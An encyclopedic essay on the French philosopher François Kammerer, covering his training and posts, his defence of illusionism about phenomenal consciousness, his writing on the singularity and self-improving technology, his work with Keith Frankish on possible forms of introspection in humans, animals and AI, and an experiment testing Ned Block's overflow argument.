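# The career and philosophical work of François Kammerer

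## Training, academic posts and range of publications

François Kammerer is a French philosopher of mind who writes on consciousness and introspection. Since 2024 he has been a researcher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, based at the Archives Henri Poincaré in Strasbourg. He is best known for defending illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist but only seems to. He has also examined what would follow for ethics if illusionism were true.

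### The basic concepts

Phenomenal consciousness covers the states there is "something it is like" to be in, such as feeling pain or seeing red. A thermostat registers the temperature of a room, but there is presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat. The definition concerns how a state feels, not what it does. Pain also makes people pull their hand off the stove and avoid the stove afterwards, and few philosophers find it mysterious that a brain could produce this behavior.

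Physicalism, which Kammerer often calls materialism, is the view that the mind is nothing over and above physical processes. It accounts well for mental functions such as memory and attention, which scientists explain by finding the mechanisms that perform them. Feeling seems harder to explain this way. Even if neuroscientists had a complete account of the brain of someone with toothache, including every cell and its effects on behaviour, it would still seem to make sense to ask why this activity hurts, or why it feels like anything. Dualists conclude that consciousness is something more than the physical. Most physicalists reply that consciousness is real and physical, and that the impression of something extra has some other explanation.

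Illusionists reject the assumption that both camps share. In a 2023 overview in French, Kammerer gives the examples of remembering the taste of a madeleine and looking at a field of rapeseed in flower. He writes that something does happen in the brain on these occasions, but it is not the felt experience that people seem to have. The position had earlier defenders, but its present name comes from a 2016 article by the philosopher Keith Frankish. Frankish describes it as a revisionary view of consciousness, since it denies the properties that philosophers traditionally thought made experience conscious.

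This is strong illusionism, which is what Kammerer means by "illusionism" without an adjective. Weak illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have. They might say that a toothache really does feel like something, but that the feeling seems non-physical when it isn't. Many ordinary physicalists could agree with that. Kammerer goes further. In a passage quoted in Closer to Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism*, he writes that for strong illusionists phenomenal states "are not to be found anywhere in reality".

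Illusionists accept that people have toothaches, wince, take painkillers and sincerely report that it hurts. They also accept that there is a real state behind the report, which they call a quasi-phenomenal state. This is a non-phenomenal state that introspection, the process by which a mind represents its own current states, misrepresents as phenomenal. Illusionists therefore have to explain why the brain so persistently seems to produce feeling, rather than how it produces feeling.

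### Education and posts

According to his *CV* (2024), Kammerer entered the École normale supérieure de Lyon, one of France's most selective schools, by competitive examination in 2005 and held its scholarship until 2011. He earned a BA in philosophy at Université Jean Moulin in Lyon in 2006. In 2010 he passed the agrégation in philosophy, a national competition that recruits secondary-school teachers and that many future academics also take. He finished his master's degree at the École normale in 2011 and began a doctorate at Université Paris-Sorbonne the same year.

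Kammerer's supervisor was Daniel Andler, a mathematical logician who had turned to the philosophy of cognitive science and founded the Department of Cognitive Studies at the École normale supérieure in Paris. In his *Academic CV* (2025), Andler describes his position as "critical naturalism", which welcomes the scientific study of the mind but does not give science the last word on human affairs. He had already supervised related theses, including Igor Pris's on the explanatory gap (2008). Kammerer defended his thesis, *Le problème de l'expérience consciente. Une tentative de dissolution* ("The Problem of Conscious Experience: An Attempted Dissolution"), on 1 December 2016. The jury awarded it "très honorable" with congratulations, the top distinction at the time.

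Besides Andler, the jury consisted of Max Kistler, Pascal Ludwig, Uriah Kriegel, Joseph Levine and David Papineau. The last three had well-known positions on consciousness, and none of them was an illusionist:

- Levine, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had coined the term "explanatory gap" in 1983 for the difficulty described above. He drew a conclusion about understanding: physicalism might be true, and people would still not see how a physical state could amount to a feeling.
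- Papineau, of King's College London and the City University of New York, was a physicalist who thought the gap came from a mistake. Phenomenal concepts, the concepts with which we think of an experience in terms of how it feels, have peculiar features that make experiences seem distinct from anything physical. He called this mistake the "antipathetic fallacy".
- Kriegel, then at the CNRS and the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, had argued that a mental state is conscious when it represents itself in the right way.

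In the abstract of a 2018 article, listed on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, Kammerer argues that the explanatory gap does not rest on any fallacy. He therefore disagrees with Papineau's kind of explanation, but he remains a physicalist.

Kammerer seems to have become an illusionist during his doctorate. An author page at the journal Argumenta, which still describes him as a doctoral student, lists his interests as the metaphysics of conscious experience and the "phenomenal concept strategy". Physicalists who follow that strategy explain dualist intuitions by how people think about their experiences, usually without denying that the experiences exist. Kammerer gave talks on it from 2011 onwards and spent the first half of 2014 as a visitor in Levine's department at Amherst. In November 2014, at a study day in Paris on the American philosopher Derk Pereboom, he spoke on how people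 in a purely physical world can think about "nonexistent qualitative features". The day after his defence, he hosted a workshop at Paris-Sorbonne, where his talk was titled "Unbelievable but true: the illusory character of consciousness".

From 2014 to 2017 he was also a lecturer at Paris-Sorbonne. In 2017–2018 he lectured at the Institut Jean Nicod of the École normale supérieure in Paris, where he organised a workshop on illusionism in May 2018. He then held a fellowship from the FNRS, the research fund of French-speaking Belgium, at the Université catholique de Louvain from 2018 to 2020. During the fellowship he made research stays at New York University (November and December 2018), the University of Crete (January 2019) and the Australian National University in Canberra (October and November 2019). He used these stays partly to try out work in progress. In New York he presented his paper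 on the challenge that illusionism faces over value, which later appeared in the journal *Ergo*. In Canberra he gave a talk on the objection that illusionism is obviously false, three years before he published an article on it.

Kammerer then held a Humboldt fellowship at Ruhr-Universität Bochum from 2020 to 2022. His host was Tobias Schlicht, professor of the philosophy of consciousness and cognition (Schlicht, *Curriculum Vitae*). Kammerer spent 2022–2023 at New York University's Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness and returned to Bochum for 2023–2024, before his CNRS appointment.

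Kammerer's French title at the CNRS, "chargé de recherches", is the same one he held at Louvain, but the CNRS post is permanent, whereas he counts Louvain among his postdoctoral positions. Oxford University Press gives the CNRS affiliation in its author note for *House of Mirrors* (2026), his book-length defence of illusionism. The laboratory, Archives Henri Poincaré – Philosophie et Recherches sur les Sciences et les Technologies, has sites in Nancy and Strasbourg. According to MISHA, a centre for the social sciences and humanities in Strasbourg, the laboratory's historians, philosophers and sociologists work together on the science and technology of the past two centuries. By that description, Kammerer's subject is towards the edge of the laboratory's work.

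### Nietzsche, the singularity and the self

In February 2024 Kammerer listed eighteen research articles in English and five in French. Nearly all concern consciousness, as do two of his three books, *Conscience et matière* (2019) and *House of Mirrors*. The exceptions are an early book on Nietzsche and three articles on technology.

*Nietzsche, le sujet, la subjectivation*, a reading of the autobiographical *Ecce Homo*, which Nietzsche wrote in 1888, came out in 2009, while Kammerer was still a student in Lyon. According to the book's description, Kammerer finds in Nietzsche, and above all in *Ecce Homo*, a strong conception of the individual and of a person's relation to himself, which raises the problem of subjectivity in a new way instead of removing it. He therefore thinks it incomplete to read Nietzsche, as many do, as a critic of the "I" who reduces the sovereign subject to an effect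 of competing wills to power.

In his first article on technology, *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique*, Kammerer (2013) argues that atheist materialists should take seriously the future birth of a god. This god would be learned, powerful and durable enough to do for humans what believers expect of a god, including resurrecting people who have already died. It would not be omniscient, omnipotent or eternal in the strict sense, and it would not have created the world. Kammerer claims only that the probability of such a birth is neither zero nor negligible. But he insists that it is physically possible, meaning that it would not require a miracle or any other breach of the laws of nature.

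Kammerer starts from an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers made in 2010. Chalmers argued that there will one day be machines as intelligent as humans, that if so there will be machines more intelligent than any human, and that if there are those, there will be machines that surpass humans by at least as much as humans surpass mice. Kammerer accepts this without defending it at length. A machine of the last kind, built of robust material and endlessly repairable, would already have some of the attributes of a god.

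He needs further assumptions to get from there to salvation. Chalmers had described four fates for humanity after such a development: extinction, isolation, subordination, and integration with the machines. Kammerer assumes integration, in which human minds eventually migrate from brains to computers. He thinks an uploaded mind would be conscious, on the functionalist view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. He notes that even contemporary dualists such as Chalmers tend to tie consciousness to functional organisation.

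Kammerer uses two cases from Chalmers to show why it is harder to say whether the uploaded mind would be the same person. Suppose a computer runs a perfect copy of a woman's mind while she is still alive. The copy is evidently someone else, and killing her would not turn it into her. Now suppose surgeons replace her neurons one by one with electronic parts that do the same job, while she stays awake. She never seems to stop being herself, yet at the end her mind runs on a machine. Kammerer admits that it is not obvious which intuition to trust, and that both may be unreliable so far from the circumstances in which people formed them. His own argument assumes a psychological theory of identity, on which a person survives if her memories and mental states continue in the right way.

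Kammerer admits that each assumption looks plausible alone but that a reader may find it hard to accept them all together. He replies that weak evidence for a very surprising thesis can be as interesting as strong evidence for one that is already credible. That is a fair defence of writing the article, but it does not show that the combined probability of so many assumptions is more than negligible. One of them is also hard to reconcile with his later illusionism. In a 2013 passage about the hard problem, he wrote that being conscious was certainly necessary for counting as a person. If "conscious" here means phenomenally conscious, an illusionist would have to conclude that there are no persons.

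Seven years later he wrote about the self without that condition. In *Self-building technologies*, Kammerer (2020) argues that technology close to what already exists could make people more fully selves than they are now. In the first of two invented cases, Professor Truffle sincerely believes that all races are intellectually equal, yet he cannot help finding his white students cleverer. He installs software that hides names and stylistic traces that might reveal a student's race, and that flags racially loaded phrases in what he is about to send. In the second, Emma loves her husband, who is ugly, but she resents him whenever she sees a handsome man. She buys augmented-reality glasses that make attractive strangers look slightly plain.

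Kammerer holds that a self must have some psychological coherence, some control over its behaviour and thinking, and some ability to represent itself accurately in a first-person way, which he calls transparency. He says these conditions are necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and that all of them come in degrees. Infants, elephants and people with severe dementia meet them less fully than healthy adults, which is why we hesitate to call them selves in the full sense. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the link between these features and selfhood broke down exactly at the level of normal adults. So a creature with more of them than a normal adult would probably be more of a self, and one with far more might be what Kammerer calls a "super-self". He is less confident about the super-self, since the link could still fail higher up the scale.

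Truffle and Emma move a little way up that scale. Their reactions now match their considered beliefs and intentions, which gives them more control and coherence. It is doubtful that they gain transparency, because neither has become better at introspection. Their picture of themselves is more accurate only because the software prevents the reactions it left out. Kammerer grants that this is a peculiar kind of improvement and that some philosophers would not count it as one. The dispositions also remain, and Emma's would presumably show again if she took off the glasses. He expects future devices to differ on this point, because they could act directly on thought and emotion instead of filtering what reaches the senses. "La liberté augmentée" ("Augmented Freedom"), published in *Intellectica* in 2021, appears from its title to continue in this direction.

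Kammerer was already an illusionist when he wrote about Truffle and Emma. He says in a footnote that he is inclined to think people suffer widespread introspective illusions, including one about the existence of phenomenal consciousness. But he sets aside the view that there are no selves, and treats selves as natural entities that exist and can be improved.

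## Why consciousness seems real: Kammerer's case for illusionism

### From phenomenal concepts to illusionism

In an early article in Argumenta (2016), Kammerer tried to defend physicalism through phenomenal concepts, using the notion of "ultimate seemings". On the usual version of this approach, a toothache is a brain state that we can think of either as a pattern of activity or in terms of how it feels. Because the two ways of thinking have so little in common, we assume they are about two different things. Papineau's antipathetic fallacy is one version of this explanation.

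By 2018 Kammerer had come to doubt it. He argued then that the explanatory gap rests on no fallacy. If so, people who feel that no description of a brain could capture a toothache are not reasoning badly, and their concept of a toothache may describe something that no brain state could be. Kammerer points out in *The illusion of conscious experience* (2019) that illusionists can accept this without giving up physicalism, because they think that nothing in the world fits the concept. Other physicalists have to explain how consciousness can be physical and still seem not to be, and he grants that philosophers disagree about whether they can. He criticises the most influential attempts in the second part of his book *Conscience et matière*, also published in 2019.

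In *La conception illusionniste de la conscience phénoménale*, his 2023 overview in French, Kammerer also gives more direct reasons for illusionism. One is that its rivals have made little progress. He traces the problem of how a physical process could become a conscious one back to the German psychiatrist Wilhelm Griesinger, who wrote in 1861 that we probably wouldn't understand the answer even if an angel came down from heaven to explain it. Physicalists face much the same puzzle today. Kammerer thinks this lack of progress should raise our confidence in illusionism, though perhaps not enough for us to believe it. He also cites Frankish's argument that we have reason to suspect phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, because it seems ineffable and fully knowable only to the person who has it, which would make it very unlike anything else in natural science.

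The most ambitious argument comes from Chalmers, who sets it out without accepting its conclusion. People's beliefs about consciousness lead them to say and write things, which are physical events. If every physical event has sufficient physical causes, it should be possible to explain why people believe they are conscious without mentioning phenomenal consciousness. But then the belief could be true only by coincidence. We are surely not right about our own experiences by coincidence, so the belief is false.

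A physicalist who believes in consciousness can reject the inference to coincidence. If a toothache is a brain state, that state may well help cause the belief that one has a toothache, even if the scientist who explains the belief never calls that state an experience. The argument therefore works better against dualists than against other physicalists. To rule out their view, Kammerer still needs his claim that these physicalists cannot account for the explanatory gap.

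Few philosophers are illusionists, but Kammerer doesn't think weak arguments are the main reason. He notes that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 4.5% of professional philosophers and 3.3% of philosophers of mind chose eliminativism about consciousness, the view that it doesn't exist. He thinks many of the others can see the force of the arguments but feel that illusionists are denying something nobody could reasonably deny.

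### The illusion meta-problem

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after being measured, but it is easy to accept that they only look that way. Now suppose someone with a toothache is told that everything seems to her exactly as it would if her tooth hurt, but that it doesn't hurt. Most people can make little sense of this, because they think that if her tooth seems to her to hurt, it does.

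Kammerer (2018), in *Can you believe it?*, calls the task of explaining this difference the illusion meta-problem, and Chalmers calls it the "resistance problem". Illusionists have to explain both why consciousness seems to exist and why we find it so hard even to consider that it might not. Kammerer suspects that they had neglected the second question because it is awkward to begin defending a position by admitting that it sounds incoherent.

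We find it hard even to imagine that our toothaches are illusory, and the firmness of our belief in them doesn't fully explain why. Kammerer is also very sure that he has two hands, and he would need a great deal of evidence to change his mind, yet he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. He uses this example against the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who thinks that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and therefore describes a complicated process as a simple "awareness". Graziano compares resistance to his theory with the resistance Newton met when he said that white light was a mixture of colours, but people who thought Newton was wrong could still understand his claim.

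An anonymous referee suggested a way to improve on Graziano's explanation. In the eighteenth century, people could not say what non-Euclidean space would be like, because nobody had worked out the alternatives. Perhaps illusionism is similarly hard to conceive now and will become easier once there is a better theory of the mind. Kammerer replies that people at the time could at least entertain the bare idea that space only appeared Euclidean, which was roughly Kant's view, whereas we struggle with even the bare idea that consciousness only appears to exist.

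Pereboom tried to show that the idea isn't so strange. He borrowed a story in which fraternity students initiating a newcomer show him a razor, blindfold him and tell him they are about to cut his throat. They touch his throat with an icicle, and for a moment he thinks he is in pain. According to Kammerer, we find the story plausible because we take the newcomer to have misjudged a feeling of cold. If we add that everything seemed to him exactly as it does in pain, we are inclined to say that he really was in pain.

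Pereboom also suggested that we trust introspection so completely because we have no independent way to check it, whereas we can check the two lines with a ruler. Kammerer answered with an imaginary particle detector that requires all the gold on Earth. Physicists could build only one, so they could never check its readings against another's, but they could easily imagine that it was faulty. When Levine objected that physicists at least know how detectors work, Kammerer instead imagined a detector left behind by visiting aliens, for entities that their science posits and ours does not. Nobody on Earth knows how it works or whether what it detects is physical, but people can still wonder whether it is broken.

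These cases show that the lack of a check isn't enough to explain our resistance, though it may still play a part. We have lived with introspection all our lives and have never caught it making this kind of mistake, which is not true of any detector. Pereboom would still need to add something, and Kammerer proposes what that might be.

Kammerer hypothesizes that introspection represents our experiences as things with which we are directly acquainted, without actually acquainting us with them. Some philosophers think that we really are acquainted with our experiences, so that nothing comes between an experience and our awareness of it. If so, there is no room for an illusion, which would explain why illusionism sounds absurd. Kammerer has to reject this view, but he thinks illusionists should explain why it is so tempting, and his hypothesis is meant to do that.

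### How we represent experience

Kammerer sketched a first version of the explanation in 2016 and worked it out in *The illusion of conscious experience*. He supposes that people have an innate theory of mind, a set of mental capacities that they use to make sense of others and of themselves. It works quickly and for the most part unconsciously, and new beliefs don't change it. When someone introspects, she applies this theory to herself. She thinks of her experience of red by combining an ordinary concept of red, the colour that tomatoes have, with a general concept of experience that the theory supplies. Kammerer sums up that general concept in four principles:

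1. Things can appear to someone, and they can appear correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear because something has affected the person inwardly, without her having to judge or decide anything. Such an inner state is an experience.
3. What appears to her is whatever her inner state most resembles.
4. An experience of a given thing is the inner state that makes that thing appear.

Kammerer claims only that people's minds are built to think of experiences according to the third principle. He does not endorse the principle himself. He thinks that experiences, as people conceive of them, would have to resemble what they present, and that no inner state works like this.

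Suppose we judge that Julie has an experience of a red rose. According to the principles, we take her to be in the inner state that most resembles the presence of a red rose. She could be in that state when there is no rose, so we can easily imagine that she is hallucinating one.

If it appears to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose, then by the third principle she must be in the inner state that most resembles such an experience. The state that most resembles it is the experience itself, so she must be having one. Likewise, for it to appear to someone that she has a toothache, she must be in the state most like having a toothache, which is having a toothache. We can't conceive of a merely apparent toothache because our concepts make it a contradiction.

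The same reasoning also supports the converse. If Julie has the experience, she is automatically in the state that most resembles it, so it must appear to her that she has it. People will therefore think that they cannot be wrong about how their experiences appear and that they cannot have an experience without its appearing to them. Philosophers have long associated these two ideas with Descartes. Kammerer considers this account an improvement on his 2016 version, which explained only the first idea and relied on an assumption that he later thought could look arbitrary.

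If the theory is correct, illusionists need to be careful with the word "seem", because in the ordinary sense, for consciousness to seem to exist is for it to exist. Kammerer therefore defines a seeming as a momentary disposition to believe something that persists whatever else we come to believe. In this sense, consciousness can seem to exist without existing. Illusionism is still hard to believe, but no harder to understand than the claim that objects don't have the colours we see on their surfaces. Kammerer accepts the odd consequence that, in the ordinary sense of "seem", it does not seem to us that we are conscious.

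Kammerer explains how the illusion could arise but gives no experimental evidence that it does arise this way. He argues that none of his assumptions is extravagant. Many psychologists and philosophers already think that we understand our own minds with the same capacities we use to understand other people's. Everyday physics is full of mistakes, such as the idea that vacuum cleaners work by a force of suction, so an everyday theory of mind could be badly wrong too. He supports the principle of resemblance with examples from the history of philosophy, including Aristotle's and Epicurus's theories of perception. These are fairly weak evidence about a theory that all humans are supposed to be born with, because philosophers may have arrived at the principle by reflection or taken it from one another.

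In a note to the published version, Kammerer says the argument doesn't depend on resemblance. Another relation would work, provided the only inner state that stands in that relation to a given experience is an experience of the same kind. This makes the theory harder to refute, but also less impressive as an explanation. The conclusion follows from resemblance because of the uncontroversial fact that everything is most like itself, but if the relation were a different one, we would want to know why people's minds use one that happens to make introspection look infallible.

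In a later article (2019), Kammerer named his general method the "evidential approach", which explains our puzzling intuitions about consciousness by looking at how the mind thinks about evidence. He has also asked whether the illusion is "rich" or "sparse". If it is sparse, introspection merely fails to represent a toothache as a brain state, and we wrongly conclude that the toothache isn't one. If it is rich, introspection represents the toothache as something that no brain state could be. Kammerer thinks the illusion is rich. He notes in the overview that the feeling that consciousness isn't material is old and seems to persist despite what people learn. If introspection only left something out, people who knew about the omission could presumably learn to stop drawing the wrong conclusion.

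### Is consciousness too obvious to deny?

Someone could accept that illusionism makes sense and still think it is obviously false. Chalmers calls this objection the "Moorean" argument, after G. E. Moore, who held up his hands to prove that there is an external world. Moore thought it more certain that he had hands than that any sceptic's premises were true. In the same way, it may be more certain that a toothache hurts than that any argument for illusionism is sound.

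Kammerer replies that we don't usually reject science because it conflicts with common sense. Atoms have no colour, though it seems obvious that a tomato is red down to its smallest parts. Special relativity shows that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference, though it seems obvious that they either do or don't. The arguments for illusionism also rest partly on science, but the comparison makes them look stronger than they are. Relativity is an established theory that contradicts common sense directly, whereas the argument Kammerer takes from Chalmers relies on a prediction that science will one day explain our beliefs about consciousness without mentioning consciousness.

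A defender of consciousness can also say that toothaches are far more obvious than anything about tomatoes or distant events. Kammerer, who examined this exchange at length in a 2022 article, replies that we can probably explain why toothaches seem so obvious without supposing that they exist. The defender may then insist that it is obvious that toothaches are obvious, and the illusionist can try to explain that too. Kammerer expects the defender to lose, because the claims soon become too complicated to call obvious.

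I don't expect this to move many of his opponents, because someone can know that her tooth hurts without having a theory of how she knows it, just as Moore could know that he had hands. Kammerer's better point is that being unable to doubt something doesn't make it reasonable to be certain of it. If his theory of introspection is right, we would be just as unable to doubt our toothaches whether or not they hurt.

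### What illusionists deny

Another objection is that illusionists win by choosing a convenient definition. They could define phenomenal consciousness as something ineffable and infallibly known. Few philosophers and even fewer scientists believe in that, so denying it would be unremarkable, and most people who believe in consciousness could fairly object that they never defined it that way. Illusionists could instead define it by pointing to examples such as toothaches and the look of a field. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a definition by example, but such a definition assumes so little that it is hard to see why anyone should deny that consciousness exists.

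Kammerer chooses the second kind, and he returned to the problem in 2025. He says that "phenomenal consciousness" means whatever we pick out when we introspect on such examples. But he denies that this makes the definition innocent. If our introspective concepts already contain a theory of experience, then pointing inwardly at a toothache and saying "this" commits us to that theory, which could be false even though we never stated it.

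Pereboom thinks the remaining disagreement is only about words. In his view, we could say that toothaches exist but are not quite what we took them to be, as people did with colours when they learned that objects don't have them in the way they seem to. Graziano worries that calling consciousness an illusion is "the kiss of death" for a theory. Kammerer doesn't object to saying that consciousness exists in some broader sense. But "phenomenal consciousness" is a technical term, and he thinks philosophers who redefined it would win agreement only because their readers misunderstood them. Readers would think the term still covered the felt toothache, when it covered only the brain state that introspection misrepresents.

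Kammerer concedes in a note that a brain state could satisfy all four principles except resemblance. It could be an inner state that makes things appear to someone, and we could name it after what it makes appear. So this version of strong illusionism depends on resemblance being essential to what we mean by an experience. If resemblance is just a mistaken belief about experiences, Pereboom seems to be right, and toothaches still exist after the discovery, as colours did. Kammerer says that whether our introspective concepts carry a theory is an empirical question. But we would also need to know which parts of that theory people could give up while still talking about the same thing, and psychologists may not be able to settle that.

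### *House of Mirrors* and Meta-Cartesianism

Oxford University Press announced Kammerer's *House of Mirrors* for October 2026, as a 360-page hardback and a free PDF. In it, Kammerer proposes a framework called Meta-Cartesianism to address the illusion meta-problem, that is, to explain why the illusion of consciousness is so much stronger and harder to grasp than other illusions. The name also fits his 2019 answer to the problem, in which people represent their own minds as if Descartes had been right about them, although he was wrong. The new framework need not keep the principle of resemblance, since Kammerer had already allowed that another relation might play the same role.

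The book also covers more ground than the papers. Besides consciousness science and ethics, Kammerer takes up epistemology, because experiences seem to help justify our beliefs. When someone sees a rose and believes that it is in front of her, many philosophers think that her visual experience makes the belief reasonable. If she has no such experience, something else must justify the belief. The natural candidate is the quasi-phenomenal state, the real brain state that she mistakes for an experience, since it carries information about the rose whether or not it feels like anything. Illusionists need an answer for the sake of their own arguments too, because these rest partly on science, which relies on observation.

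## Introspection and the science of consciousness: work with Keith Frankish and others

If phenomenal consciousness is an illusion, introspection produces that illusion. Much of Kammerer's joint work is about introspection, both in imaginary minds built differently from ours and in people in laboratory experiments. He has worked on imaginary minds with Keith Frankish of the University of Sheffield, who named illusionism.

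### Frankish and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*

Frankish's 2016 article on illusionism was a target article, published with comments by other researchers and a reply from Frankish. He argued that illusionists replace the "hard problem" of how a brain could produce feeling with the "illusion problem" of how the illusion of feeling arises and why it is so powerful. Kammerer's comment was about the illusion's power, which he later studied as the illusion meta-problem. In his reply, *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish agreed that we have a powerful intuition that phenomenal consciousness is real. But he thought that while the neuroscience of consciousness is still rudimentary, the rational policy is to distrust that intuition and see how far illusionist research can get.

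Kammerer later edited three special issues of the same journal. The 2019 and 2020 issues were on the "meta-problem of consciousness", the problem of explaining why people think consciousness poses a hard problem. His article on the evidential approach appeared in the 2019 issue. The 2023 issue was on introspection, and he and Frankish wrote its target article.

### Designing an introspective mind

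The project seems to have begun in 2019, when Kammerer gave talks on "alternative introspection" in Fribourg and Liège. In *What forms could introspective systems take?* (2023), Kammerer and Frankish set aside the long dispute about how humans introspect and ask how any mind, natural or artificial, could introspect. We know there are other ways of perceiving, because bats find their way by echo and snakes see infrared. We have no such familiar examples for introspection, so it is easy to assume that ours is the only kind.

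Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as any process by which a system represents its own current mental states and can use the information to control what it is doing. Someone who notices a strong temptation to start an argument, for instance, can leave the room. The system need only register that it is in one type of state rather than another, without representing that state as mental. Their definition leaves out privacy, a first-person point of view and special authority about one's own mind, which philosophers have often tied to introspection. As illusionists, they think we may be deeply mistaken about our own minds, and they don't want to build our mistakes into a definition meant for other creatures.

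Next they imagine a simple mind that perceives, believes and wants things but cannot introspect, and ask what an engineer would have to decide when adding an introspective device.

- The device can be more or less direct. A mercury thermometer responds to the temperature itself, while the figure in a weather app has gone through many steps before it reaches the screen.
- Its output can be more or less conceptual. At one end it resembles a sensation, and at the other a belief that the system can combine with its other beliefs and reason from.
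- It can be more or less flexible, depending on how far the rest of the mind can change the way it works. People can learn the norms of a new culture, but they can't make a visual illusion go away by learning that it is one.

The engineer must also choose what Kammerer and Frankish call a repertoire, meaning which states the device tells apart and how it describes them. Humans plausibly distinguish beliefs from desires and perceiving from thinking, and they describe some states as being about something and some as phenomenal. Another creature might sort its states by how much energy they use, or its beliefs by whether it acquired them before the age of twelve. A mind might also have several devices, which could pool their results or work separately and compete for control of behaviour. Kammerer and Frankish write a possible form of introspection as *u*{*D*₁*R*₁, *D*₂*R*₂, …}, where each *D*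 is a device, each *R* is its repertoire, and *u* represents how unified the devices are. This is only a notation so far, since they don't say how to measure *u*.

Two of their imaginary creatures are far apart on all three scales. The first cannot detect its emotions directly. When part of its brain detects a raised voice, rapid gestures and frightened faces nearby, the creature sees the colour red. If it acts sad, it sees blue. This device is indirect and its output is a sensation. In the simplest version it is also inflexible, so the creature can't learn new colours for finer shades of emotion. The second creature, a "neuralist", introspects in the vocabulary of neuroscience, as the philosopher Paul Churchland imagined future humans doing. If its device monitors its brain directly, as Churchland supposed, the creature notices its anger as a change in dopamine levels and in the firing rates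 of certain pathways. It applies learned concepts, which it can revise when the science improves.

If both creatures are angry while sitting silently in an empty room, the first sees no red and doesn't know that it is angry. If it played an angry character on stage, it would probably see red without being angry. The neuralist knows about its anger in the empty room, but it will describe its state wrongly if its neuroscience is wrong.

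The neuralist also interests illusionists because it would presumably never wonder how a brain state could be anger, since its anger appears to it as a brain state. If such a creature is possible, the hard problem may come from how humans introspect rather than from having a mind. Kammerer and Frankish also describe a "phenomenalist", which represents every state it detects as a basic feeling, as different from the others as red is from green for us. They leave open whether any creature could introspect efficiently in these ways. Until that is settled, the neuralist example shows only that we can describe a mind that wouldn't be puzzled by consciousness.

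### The commentaries and AI systems

Kammerer and Frankish also respond to the objection that a system without phenomenal consciousness has no genuine mental states, and so nothing to introspect. They deny the premise, as illusionists must, but add that people who accept it can call the system's states "mental*" and its self-monitoring "introspection*" and still study the same questions, including how the system represents these states and what it can do with the information.

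Stoljar's *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, one of fifteen commentaries, argues that the definition is too general to identify any research programme. A case in the target article suggests why someone might think so. Kammerer and Frankish say that a scientist who works out her mental states from brain scans is not introspecting, because with current technology she usually couldn't use the results to control her behaviour at the time. By that reasoning, she would apparently be introspecting if her scanner were fast enough. Kammerer and Frankish call the definition a working one, and suggest that readers who prefer a richer notion treat the project as a study of introspection* instead. Stoljar thinks that one could narrow the definition, but that the resulting programme would have a different shape from theirs.

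The target article maps theories of human introspection as points in a space whose axes are directness, conceptuality and flexibility. *A Framework for Self-Representational Capacities?* raises a related doubt about whether such an ambitious map is feasible. It distinguishes between real systems, models of them, and the frameworks in which people build models. Models simplify, and two theories that leave out different things may not be comparable on the same axes. Kammerer and Frankish call their map a first sketch and accept that people will disagree about where a theory belongs on it. Dołęga, in *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, is more favourable and calls the framework an attractive tool for evaluating and developing accounts of introspection.

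*More Possibilities for Introspection*, the reply to the commentaries, is longer than the target article. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Kammerer and Frankish first answer their critics, then test the framework against existing theories, and finally consider possible variations in humans, animals and current AI systems.

In the target article, Kammerer and Frankish had already predicted that sophisticated artificial agents would need to monitor themselves. A care robot would need mental concepts close to ours to talk to its patients. Agents that mostly communicate with one another would not, and if they improved themselves without human help, they might come to introspect in ways we would find very strange. Some existing AI architectures can already represent which internal resources are available, or whether they have the knowledge a task requires. Kammerer and Frankish also think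 disunified introspection may be useful to machines. Attackers can break into an artificial system in a way they can't break into a brain, so the system may be safer with several independent monitors watching the same process.

*Studying introspection in animals and AIs* calls these remarks "quite brief" and adds guidance on method. The difficulty is now easy to see with language models, which produce fluent descriptions of mental states. By Kammerer and Frankish's definition, a model that says it is uncertain is introspecting only if it represents a current state of its own and could use that information, for example to check its answer.

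Introspection is hard to isolate, even in humans. If two people describe what they see differently, they may have seen different things, introspected differently, or used words differently. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) proposes addressing this with measures that separate introspective capacity from response biases and from the process being introspected. Such experiments typically compare how confident someone is with how often she is right. They are well suited to measuring how accurately a system tracks its own performance. But two creatures could be equally well calibrated while one described its states as feelings and the other as brain activity, and Kammerer and Frankish are interested in that difference too.

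### Do people see more than they can report?

In an earlier experimental paper, Kammerer had asked people detailed questions about what they seemed to see. The project began at a CNRS summer school in 2014 and led to a 2021 article with Florian Cova of the University of Geneva and Maxence Gaillard of the University of Tokyo. The article targeted an argument by the philosopher Ned Block, who distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, action and speech. Block argues that the two differ in fact because we experience more than we can access, which he describes as phenomenal consciousness "overflowing" access.

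The best-known evidence comes from George Sperling, who in 1960 flashed grids of up to twelve letters at people for half a second or less. They could name only about four. But if a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, they could name almost all of that row, whichever it was. Block concludes that they had experienced every letter in detail and lacked only the working memory to report them all. His opponents reply that the details were stored unconsciously until the tone sounded, and that before then people were conscious only of fragments, or of letters in general without their particular shapes.

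Both sides can explain the scores. Block defends his explanation by saying that participants typically report having seen all the letters, and that we should believe them unless we have evidence that they are wrong. In *Is the phenomenological overflow argument really supported by subjective reports?*, Cova, Gaillard and Kammerer traced the claim about participants' reports through the literature. Many of the citations led to Sperling's own paper, which had five participants and only a few informal remarks about what they said. Others led to early twentieth-century studies with three participants each, including the experimenter.

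They therefore ran a version of Sperling's experiment with fifty people who had no training in introspection. Each grid had twelve letters, and there was no tone, because a tone might have changed the experience they wanted to ask about. On average, participants named 4.2 letters correctly. After each of three blocks, participants chose the best description of what they had experienced. Between 16 and 20% said they had seen all the letters in detail, 34 to 38% said they had seen them all but not in detail, and 40 to 48% said they had seen only some. When interviewers later described the rival hypotheses, 22% chose one like Block's and 72% chose the alternative.

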